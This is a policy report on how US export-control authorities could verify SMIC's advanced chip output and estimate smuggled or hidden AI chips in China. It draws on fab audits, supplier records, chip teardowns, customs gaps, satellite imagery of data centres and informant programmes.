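BIS has tried to distinguish advanced fabs from less advanced ones in its rules. Its December 2024 rule on chipmaking equipment created an exception that lets less advanced fabs receive some goods under strict conditions. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the rule also gave exporters eight new warning signs to look for. Exporters check for these before the sale, when the fab has not yet used the machine.

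### What an inspector would examine inside

With full access, an auditor could answer the question fairly well from four kinds of evidence:

- **The tool list** shows which machines the fab has, where they stand and how they are configured. It reveals what the fab could make.
- **Process recipes** are the settings for each step, such as temperature, gas flow and time. An advanced process has more steps and tighter settings.
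- **Wafer logs** record every machine that each wafer visits. They show what the fab has actually made and how much of it worked.
- **Masks** are the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip. An engineer can measure the pattern and see which process it is for.

The logs are the most useful because a fab needs them to run and would find it hard to fake them consistently. A DUV machine cannot print the finest patterns of a 7 nm chip in a single exposure, so the fab must build them up in several rounds, and advanced wafers therefore take much more machine time.

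Suppose an older wafer needs 10 passes through the DUV machines and an advanced one needs 30. The machines log 300,000 passes in a month, and the fab reports making 15,000 older wafers. Those wafers would account for 150,000 passes, leaving another 150,000, enough for 5,000 advanced wafers. The fab might have an innocent explanation, such as test wafers or repeated steps, but the auditor could then ask for evidence.

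Even an honest chipmaker would resist such an inspection. A recipe can take years of experiments to develop, and a competitor who read it could skip many of them. A rival or customer could learn from the logs what share of the chips work, and use that to estimate the fab's costs. The masks contain designs that customers own and expect the fab to keep secret. Some of the people best qualified to audit a fab have worked for its competitors. A refusal from SMIC is therefore weak evidence that it has something to hide, even before considering what Beijing would allow.

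The auditor could reduce the risk by collecting only the number of passes per wafer, without the settings. It could also choose wafers at random, measure the spacing of their finest lines and tell BIS only whether any spacing was below the permitted limit. This would protect most of the recipe, but the auditor would still need to choose the wafers in person and be sure that the fab had not hidden a second production line.

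### Evidence from suppliers

Without access, BIS can start with the suppliers' maintenance records, which may show how heavily the fab uses each machine. Orders for parts that wear out with use also give a rough idea of how much a machine has run. The laser in a DUV machine, for example, needs new components after a certain number of pulses.

But a heavily used machine may only be printing large numbers of 28 nm wafers. A fab can also stockpile parts, take them from another machine or buy them from an unofficial dealer. And the records don't cover the fabs BIS most needs to check, because American suppliers are not allowed to service fabs that they know make advanced chips.

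Sales of materials have a similar weakness. A fab uses more gases, light-sensitive coatings and cleaning supplies as its output rises, but many of these are the same for old and new processes. Distributors can also hide the buyer. Kharon reports that Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian firm, sold brushes for chipmaking to two SMIC companies, sometimes directly and sometimes through distributors. The firm had no formal export compliance procedures at the time, and BIS fined it more than $1.5 million in April 2026.

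Suppliers' records can at least reveal that a fab is being built. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* lists what the German engineering firm's Chinese subsidiary arranged for SMIC's Beijing company in 2021 and 2022: 450 flowmeters, 75 exhaust flowmeters, 352 pressure transmitters, six devices to protect against voltage drops and one controller. An engineer might be able to estimate the size of a fab from such a list, but these are ordinary industrial parts that would not show which chips it was going to make. Distributors in China supplied them, so American customs records would not have shown a shipment to SMIC. BIS learned of the transfers because Exyte reported itself.

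### Evidence from satellites, accounts and insiders

Satellite images can show a new building, its size, its power lines and cooling equipment, and any bridge to the fab next door. This would help with a plant that its owner does not advertise, such as 8a. But the images can't show the machines under the roof, and a 28 nm fab and a 7 nm fab can look much the same from above.

SMIC is a listed company and publishes accounts, but these combine results from old and new processes. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) reports record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China. The company said demand for AI-related chips had grown faster than it expected. Its examples were specialty memory, controller chips and "BCD" chips, which mainly manage power. A fab can make many of these with older processes,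 so the growth in demand is not necessarily evidence of advanced production.

Even a large advanced line might not stand out in SMIC's total revenue. If SMIC sold 10,000 advanced wafers a month at an assumed $10,000 each, they would bring in $300 million a quarter, or about 9% of its revenue. Higher prices for older chips could account for a change of that size.

People who work in the industry can provide much more detail. Reuters' sources on Hua Hong described the process, the planned output and the help of SiCarrier, an equipment maker backed by Huawei. But outsiders cannot question an unnamed source or see the documents behind the claim, and a source may exaggerate China's progress or play it down. These reports are most persuasive when a finished chip later confirms them.

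### What teardowns have established

In a teardown, a laboratory buys a product, removes the chip, cuts through it and photographs its layers with electron microscopes. The spacing of the wires and transistors shows which process the fab used. Nobody has to enter China, and the fab cannot change the evidence after selling the chip.

For SMIC, this method has produced the strongest public evidence:

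- **2022:** Analysts reported that SMIC was shipping its first 7 nm chips, which it made with a process called N+1.
- **September 2023:** TechInsights, a Canadian teardown firm, found that SMIC had made the main processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone with a second 7 nm process, N+2.
- **December 2025:** TechInsights found a third process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030 processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. Reuters' *Huawei Smartphone Uses Chinese Kirin 9030 Chip* (2025) quotes its conclusion that N+3 is still "substantially less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.
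- **June 2026:** A second laboratory examined the same processor and measured a smallest wire spacing of 32.5 nm.

The last result comes from *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It reports that N+3's wire spacing is about 10% tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors. This doesn't mean SMIC has overtaken Intel, because wire spacing is only one part of a process and Intel chose not to use its tightest setting. Overall, N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6 process. Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab* puts N+3's density 38% behind that of the densest version of Intel's process.

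The wire spacing also shows how SMIC must have made the chip. The smallest spacing that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

0.5 × wavelength / numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nm and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 71 nm. Splitting the pattern in two brings that down to about 36 nm, which is still more than 32.5. SMIC therefore had to divide the finest patterns further, and STEEL Team and colleagues likewise attribute the chip's density to "aggressive" repeated patterning with DUV machines. Every extra round takes machine time and can introduce defects, so N+3 is probably expensive to run.

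A teardown shows that SMIC can make a chip, but it doesn't show how many SMIC makes, how many it discards or which building they come from. The evidence also arrives late, because a laboratory can't buy the chip until Huawei puts it on sale. Phones are easy to buy, but an AI processor that goes straight from Huawei to a data centre is harder to get, and a chip for the military may never reach a laboratory.

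### China's ban on TechInsights

On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights and nine of its subsidiaries on its Unreliable Entity List. TechInsights had spent two years revealing how Huawei made its chips and how far it still relied on foreign ones. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reports that the listing bars the firm from doing business with anyone in China. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, showed no end date for the listing in mid-2026.

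The ban has not stopped TechInsights, which published its N+3 finding two months later and a detailed analysis of the materials and structure of a related Huawei processor in March 2026. Huawei sells millions of phones, and a laboratory can get one through a reseller. The ban may be a bigger obstacle when getting a sample requires a contact inside China, such as a data centre worker with access to Huawei's AI processors. That person would now risk punishment for dealing with TechInsights.

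SemiAnalysis opened its own laboratory in Oregon in 2026 to compete with TechInsights. BIS benefits from having more than one laboratory, because China would have to ban each one and a second can catch the first's mistakes. BIS could also buy samples itself and distribute them, so that no laboratory would have to deal with a Chinese seller.

### How many AI dies could SMIC make?

A die is the piece of silicon that a fab cuts from a wafer, and a finished chip may contain one die or several. Take a die of 665 mm², about the reported size of the main one in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 mm², which would be enough for 106 of these dies if they could fill it completely. Rectangles do not fit neatly into a circle. A common formula subtracts those lost at the edge:

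π × 300² / (4 × 665) − π × 300 / √(2 × 665) ≈ 106 − 26 = 80.

The number of good dies is then the number of wafers times 80 times the yield (the share of dies that work). If SMIC used 10,000 wafers a month for these dies, a yield of 20% would give 160,000 good dies a month and a yield of 50% would give 400,000. Neither the number of wafers nor the yield is public, so the table varies both.

| Wafers a month | Good dies at 20% yield | Good dies at 50% yield |
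|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 400,000 |
| 20,000 | 320,000 | 800,000 |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, although none of the assumptions is extreme. If each AI processor needs two dies, the number of processors is half the number of dies. Any estimate of China's national stock of AI chips is subject to this uncertainty.

Yield is especially hard to guess for large dies. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random and one defect ruins a die. The yield is then

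*Y* = e^(−*A* × *D*),

where *A* is the area of the die in square centimetres and *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre. For a die of 6.65 cm², a yield of 20% means 0.24 defects per square centimetre, and a yield of 50% means 0.10. For a phone processor of 1.3 cm², the same defect rates would give yields of 73% and 87%. SMIC could therefore supply Huawei's phones quite comfortably at either rate, while its output of AI dies differed by a factor of two and a half. A shop full of Huawei phones reveals little about how many AI processors the same fab can produce.

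The model is rough because defects tend to cluster, and a designer can save some damaged dies by switching off the faulty part. An auditor with a month of wafer logs could replace both guesses with counts. Without the logs, a good approach would be to look for evidence that rules out part of the table. For instance, if a supplier's records showed that SMIC lacked the machines to make 20,000 advanced wafers a month, BIS could ignore the bottom row.

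### Fining the suppliers

BIS cannot enter SMIC's fabs, but it can punish the companies that equip them. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a large American equipment maker, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over ion implanters sent to China without a licence. BIS (2026) called this its second-highest penalty ever. BIS did not name the buyer, but Kharon identifies it as SMIC.

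In September 2020, before the Entity List decision, BIS had told Applied Materials in a letter that it needed a licence to sell SMIC certain items. The company feared that waiting would put $1 billion a year in business at risk. It began assembling the implanters partly in the United States and finishing them in South Korea, reasoning that they would then count as foreign goods. Tom's Hardware counts 56 exports or attempted exports between November 2020 and July 2022. Applied Materials (2026) blames a misunderstanding of the rules. BIS agreed that the company had misread the law but still imposed the maximum penalty, which is twice the value of the goods.

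Whether that is enough to deter a supplier depends on its profits and on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company earns 40 cents on every dollar of sales. A fine of two dollars for every dollar sold makes illegal sales unprofitable on average only if the chance of paying it is above

0.40 / 2 = 20%.

A supplier also risks its reputation and its other export licences, so the real threshold is probably lower. But the penalty came more than three years after the last shipment, and SMIC presumably still has the machines.

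Exyte paid a much lighter penalty of $1.5 million, about half the $2.85 million value of the goods, after it reported and investigated the transfers. Its Chinese subsidiary knew that SMIC would receive the parts but did not know that American law covered sales between companies inside China. The gap between the two penalties gives suppliers a good reason to report their own violations, and BIS needs those reports because it has few other ways to learn what reaches a closed fab.

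The Applied Materials settlement also requires several audits of the company's export compliance programme. Those audits do not need China's consent. BIS could extend the idea by having an auditor read suppliers' service and spare-parts records for every fab on a watch list, although Chinese law might stop some records from leaving China.

### Cutting off parts and service

BIS can also withhold what the machines need to keep running. Since October 2022 American citizens and residents have needed a licence to support fabs that make advanced chips in China, and American suppliers withdrew staff from some of those fabs. The April 2026 order on Hua Hong covered materials as well as tools.

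A fab can survive for a while without foreign help by using up its stock of parts, dismantling spare machines and training its own engineers. It may also find other suppliers, and Newsmax reports that Hua Hong might replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the order had to include shipments from the American companies' overseas subsidiaries "to have any effect". According to Chinese state media, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a Chinese lithography company, claims that its machines have already helped to produce more than 10 million wafers. These are "dry" machines, which cannot print patterns as fine as the DUV machines used to make SMIC's 7 nm chips.

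The pressure would be much stronger if the Netherlands and Japan applied the same restrictions. In October 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives complained that differences between the three countries' rules had let foreign suppliers sell to Chinese companies that American suppliers could not sell to. It called for broader bans on equipment and for controls on the components that China needs to build its own equipment. Allied governments have understandable reasons to hesitate. Their companies would lose sales, China might retaliate, and the governments may doubt that Washington will keep its own rules when it wants a trade deal.

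They have some evidence for that doubt. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported in June 2026 that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. A committee of officials had already approved adding CXMT, China's top memory chipmaker, and more than 100 other companies were waiting. Reuters' sources said the administration was trying to avoid more tension with Beijing.

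When a supplier withdraws its engineers, it also stops learning what happens inside the fab, and so does BIS if the supplier was sharing that information. An engineer who visits every week can see new machines arriving, how busy the line is and whether a supposedly old process has gained unusual steps. Losing this information is worth accepting at a fab that is certainly making advanced chips, because the engineers' maintenance would help it make more.

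At a fab whose purpose is unclear, BIS could instead allow servicing on the condition that the supplier reports how each machine is used. However, this would expose the supplier's engineers to the same legal risks in China that private auditors face. Automatic readings that the fab sends to the supplier would be safer for the engineers, but the fab could alter them more easily.

### The dies Huawei got from TSMC

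Huawei has also obtained AI dies from a fab that cooperates with American rules. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but in 2024 a TechInsights teardown found a TSMC die in a Huawei Ascend 910B processor. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* says TSMC could face a $1 billion fine.

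The alleged total of more than two million chips is very large compared with what SMIC might make. At 10,000 wafers a month, SMIC would have needed between five months and a little over a year to make two million chips if each were a 665 mm² die. An accurate inspection of SMIC during that period could still have missed most of Huawei's supply.

TSMC could find out what it was making without covert access, because it had the design. But CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that contract chipmakers, or foundries, found it very hard to detect when a customer misrepresented its chip's performance. A foundry may make only the bare die, which another company then combines with memory and other dies, and the finished product can be far more powerful than the customer admits.

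### Making foundries vet chip designers

In January 2025 BIS responded with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reverses the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that any processor it makes at 16 or 14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip. In its original form, the rule gave the foundry three main ways to overcome this:

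1. The designer is one that BIS has approved, or one that counts as "authorized" because of where it is based and what it agrees to report.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirms the same kind of limit.

Transistor count is a useful test because a powerful AI processor needs a great many transistors, and a packager can estimate the number without trusting what the designer says about its customers. An authorized designer must be based in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries and have no parent company in China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* adds that the designer must give the foundry information about its business, which the foundry passes on to BIS. Designers would have had to apply for full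 approval in April 2026 to keep their status, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December.

The rule of 19 November 2026 closed two of the routes for Chinese designers. National Law Review explains that a foundry or packager can no longer rely on its own confirmation if the designer is based in China, certain other countries or the five newly controlled ones, or has a parent company there. The designer generally has to be approved or authorized. If it is neither, shipping a restricted chip it designed requires a licence, whatever the destination.

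TSMC and Samsung immediately suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers while they applied for licences, according to Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The deliveries included smartphone processors, for which the newspaper expected BIS to grant permission. Samsung's customers included Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The rule also affects companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight point out that designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so those without full approval face immediate disruption.

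The presumption is much stronger here than against a data centre that already has its chips, because TSMC can withhold the wafers until the customer answers. TSMC also has other customers and a lot to lose from a fine, so it has good reason to ask difficult questions. The presumption's main remaining weakness is that a designer in an allied country could secretly work for Huawei and still look eligible on paper. BIS could test for this by sending teardown images of Chinese AI processors to the foundries and asking them to search their design files for a match. TSMC found such a match in 2024, but with this test BIS would not have to wait for a commercial laboratory to discover one by chance.

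A Chinese designer that TSMC turns away may take its order to SMIC, which has no reason to report it to BIS. Reuters' sources say Huawei plans to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong, which would give BIS a second closed fab to watch.

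## Estimating hidden chips and data centres from outside

AI chips in China must be housed somewhere and use a great deal of electricity when running, whether they came from licensed sales, smugglers or SMIC's own production lines. BIS can therefore learn something about them without entering the country. It can estimate how many chips China has and subtract those that researchers have located, or it can look for data centres from above. Both methods are better at measuring a country's computing power than at finding a particular chip.

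### Adding up the chips

The accounting method relies on a simple sum:

hidden chips = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips − located chips.

The total must also exclude chips that have broken or left the country. Because an old chip does much less work than a new one, researchers usually count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit but cautions that it leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

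Legal imports are the easiest part to count because exporters keep sales records. One example is the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American controls. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. Domestic production is much less certain because SMIC keeps its output and yield secret. Smuggled chips are also hard to count because there are no public records of them.

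Customs data can reveal some smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap of more than $3 billion, but the two customs services might also have classified the same goods differently. The comparison also misses any servers that smugglers declared as something else, such as tea or toys.

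### How researchers estimate smuggling

Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It models two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large orders directly from server builders or chipmakers, and send part of each order to China.

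Grunewald and Fist used news reports, where they could, to set ranges for figures such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. A computer then repeatedly picked random values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible totals. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called this data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they do not have, or the same chips as another dealer.

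Epoch AI's report, by Isabel Juniewicz, estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately at each of those points.

For the first estimate, Epoch listed the diversions alleged in court cases and press reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations make up almost 90% of that total. Epoch discounted the total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to allow for undetected smuggling.

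Suppose that 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 really arrived. The total then depends on how much of the smuggling investigators and journalists have found:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 163,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 10% | 1,300,000 |

Epoch's full model for this approach gives similar figures, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch's median detection rate of about 25% is based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable for commercial smugglers, but a military buyer with government help might be much harder to catch than a tax evader.

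For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. Each generally sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, although a few may have sold more while the H20 was restricted. Epoch then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of about 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

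Averaging the two approaches narrows the range. That is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent, and some of the same press reports feed into both. The agreement between published estimates is also less reassuring than it looks:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
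| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk projected forward from Grunewald and Fist's CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch modelled its dealers on their work. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how many chips a typical dealer sells, the mistake probably affects all three estimates.

### Why the remainder is so uncertain

If Epoch's median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production, so smuggled chips would bring the total to about 1.9 million. At the low end of Epoch's smuggling range, the total would be about 1.5 million, with 19% of it smuggled, and at the high end it would be about 2.8 million, with 57% smuggled. These totals exclude chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

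Even a small error in such a total is large compared with what BIS is looking for. A 10% error in two million chips is 200,000 chips, enough for what would have been one of the world's largest AI data centres a year or two ago.

Subtraction makes this worse. Suppose researchers estimate that China has two million H100-equivalents and locate 1.5 million of them, with an error of 10% in each figure. The remainder is 500,000, but if the errors are independent, its own error is

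√(200,000² + 150,000²) = 250,000.

A 10% error in each figure has become a 50% error in the remainder. As researchers locate more chips, the remainder shrinks but the error does not, so the method becomes less reliable as the search for a last hidden stock nears its end.

Bookkeeping mistakes can matter as much as smuggling. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction to its database of who owns the world's chips. Epoch had failed to subtract some of Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category called "Other", which inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That mistake was larger than Epoch's median estimate of all the smuggling into China.

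### Finding data centres from above

A data centre is easier to find than the chips inside it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation gets from a satellite image to a number of chips:

1. Researchers find a possible site through news reports, company announcements, permits or older databases.
2. They look for equipment that distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects it to the grid. In China the substation is often inside a building of its own, but the cables still show.
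3. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove.
4. They convert this into the power available for computing and divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment.

At a Google data centre in Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied a cooling capacity of about 210 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch reckons that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling equipment specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two, but Epoch has not seen any that large in the cases it could check. However, it adjusted its model to fit some of those cases, so the model may be less accurate at a new site.

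Mistaking the type of cooling can ruin an estimate. Epoch first mistook the equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. In another example, from the Federation of American Scientists' study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch's estimates for Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The published figure of 300 MW fell within that range, but the range was wide enough that a second large data centre could go unnoticed.

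Grid connections can help narrow estimates of a data centre's power supply. The FAS study compared a new substation at Colossus with a similar one that the local utility had rated at 150 MW, and inferred that the new one could supply about the same. The utility's announcement confirmed this estimate. In a country that refuses inspection, the government may control the utility and publish nothing.

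### One large site or ten small ones

Suppose China wanted to hide 100,000 H100s. If each needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the servers and cooling, a single site would need

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW.

The assumption is realistic, since the published figures for Colossus (300 MW for 200,000 chips) work out to 1.5 kW per chip. A 140 MW site needs large cooling equipment and a strong grid connection, both hard to hide from a satellite. Splitting the chips between ten sites does not change the total power, but each site needs only 14 MW.

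| Number of sites | Chips at each | Power at each | Chance of finding them by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 140 MW | Good, once somebody knows where to look |
| 2 | 50,000 | 70 MW | Fair |
| 10 | 10,000 | 14 MW | Poor |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Very poor |

The last column is a rough judgement based on what researchers track. FAS concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities, without the usual outward signs. Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. Large sites can also be hard to identify. A standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, although Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

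Training a large model is slower and more difficult when the chips are split across ten sites. But a company that only wants to run finished models can easily spread its chips across many buildings, so an inspector looking for large training sites could miss most of that work.

Smuggled Nvidia chips are also easier to hide than Chinese ones. Epoch's figures imply that computing equipment at the two Chinese sites described below uses 1.8 to 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical multiplier of 1.3 to account for the rest of the site, for a total of 2.3 to 2.7 kW. Huawei chips with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would therefore need about 230 to 270 MW. Chips in storage need almost no power, so if 600,000 H200s really are in Hong Kong warehouses, monitoring cooling towers will not find them.

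### Two data centres in Inner Mongolia

Researchers have already used these methods on large sites in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data centre near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, from land clearing in October 2023 to three working buildings in August 2026. Epoch estimated its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 MW of computing equipment. To judge whether a building was running, analysts looked for coloured smears on the cooling fans, which appear when a blade moves while the satellite takes its picture. They also looked for cars parked outside and water vapour above the towers.

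Heat is another sign of a working data centre. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal satellite images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images, at 3.5 metres per pixel, show when a data centre starts up. It also told DataCentreNews UK that they can show which cooling systems and substations are under load. Even if the seller's claims are right, heat doesn't show whether a building is running AI models for a shopping website or a missile programme.

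Less is known about the other site, in Ulanqab, east of Hohhot. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the campus has 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 MW of computing equipment. It lists ByteDance as both the owner and the user of the chips, but marks both entries "speculative". Epoch also assumes that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C. If the buildings held H100s instead, the same electricity could run about 200,000 of them.

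Epoch's database has a serious weakness for anyone looking for smuggled chips. When Epoch does not know which chips a building holds, it infers the type from its estimates of which companies own which chips. It could therefore list a data centre full of smuggled Nvidia chips as one that holds Huawei chips.

Chinese official figures provide a rough check. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, reported in May that Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS of AI computing power, about 17% of the national total, which implies about 1,630 EFLOPS nationwide. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. The national total is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s if officials count 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if they count 8-bit ones. Epoch's estimates for the two sites that month come to about 325 EFLOPS in 8-bit operations, more than the official figure for the whole region. The officials were probably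 counting 16-bit operations, but Epoch's estimates could instead be too high.

Epoch also relied on Chinese disclosures about Horinger, including a local government notice that a building was finished and a reported figure for how full the racks were. Beijing could stop publishing such details if it thought they helped BIS.

Nobody has a complete map of the world's AI chips and data centres. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Coverage of China may well be lower, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat an earlier set of Epoch's Chinese data as a lower bound. There are many sites to check in China. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024.

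### Where outside methods stop

Researchers disagree about how much satellites could help check compliance with an international agreement on AI. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. FAS replies that images can still confirm construction and support broad estimates of capacity, and recommends them as one of several verification methods. Neither side thinks satellites can identify the chips inside a building. They disagree mostly about how much images reveal about power use, and Epoch's later work supports FAS on that point.

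Satellite and aerial images are most useful for checking a specific claim. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but satellite images suggested that they were still nearing completion in August. In Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre when the company had sought permits for 15. It began removing the extra turbines after complaints. An agreement that required countries to declare their large data centres would give analysts many more claims to check. But FAS considers images poorly suited to finding undeclared data centres from scratch, and nobody could charter a plane over a Chinese site without permission.

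CNAS recommends measuring smuggling from outside China. Owners of chips in other countries would periodically prove that their chips are not in China, using the delay-based checks described earlier. BIS would learn which chips had gone missing and who had bought them. This needs the cooperation of the owners and perhaps their governments, but not of Beijing. It would not cover chips that China makes itself or imports legally.

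Outside observers can estimate how much computing power a site could hold, but they need access to learn which chips it holds, who is using them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald's on-site inspections can identify the chips by their serial numbers. Finding out who is using them and for what requires logs or information from people who know.

### Rewards for informants

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese data centres comes from people who work with them. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* traces reports of a roughly one-gigawatt site to people familiar with the project, not to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company involved. Satellite analysts can use a tip like this to decide where to look, then check images of the site for construction.

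CNAS wants Congress to pay informants who report export-control violations. Its model is the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011. In April 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to create a similar programme for export controls. CNAS also suggests letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty.

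An informant would receive between $25 million and $76 million from a penalty the size of Applied Materials' $252 million. Informants could also help BIS make up for its limited enforcement budget. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than twice what BIS spends on enforcement in a year.

Rewards for informants would probably work best outside China, for example with a salesperson at a server company or a warehouse worker in Malaysia. BIS can fine an American supplier and share the money with the informant. It has little chance of collecting from a Chinese data centre with no assets abroad, so an engineer who exposed one might get nothing. Congress could solve this by paying for useful information from a fixed fund, whether or not a penalty followed.

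Reporting restricted chips from inside China would still be dangerous. Epoch notes that selling them is not illegal within China, but telling a foreign government about them may break Chinese laws on state secrets or espionage. Only a few people may know what is in a particular server room, so a sudden American sanction could help identify the source. A large payment from abroad would also be hard to explain. BIS should not encourage people inside China to collect documents for it, and it should not act on a tip from there in a way that could expose the source until it has other evidence.

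Rewards also attract people who exaggerate or make things up, so BIS should pay only for details it can check, such as serial numbers that match a manufacturer's records.

### Good enough for policy, good enough to punish

The estimates are uncertain, but Congress does not need to know whether the true figure is 400,000 or 900,000 to decide that enforcement is too weak. Even at the bottom of Epoch's range, smugglers had supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power, which would be enough to justify spending a few million dollars a year on auditors or requiring location checks on exported chips.

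Estimates made from outside cannot show that a named company broke the law. The gap in the Malaysian trade figures, for example, does not identify any importer. It would also be indefensible to punish ByteDance for what may be in a building it may not use.

Accounting is more useful when it covers one company. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 gives BIS a good reason to hold back further shipments and ask where the processors are. It does not prove smuggling, because some could be in storage, in transit or left out of the count, and Epoch's model allows that none reached China.

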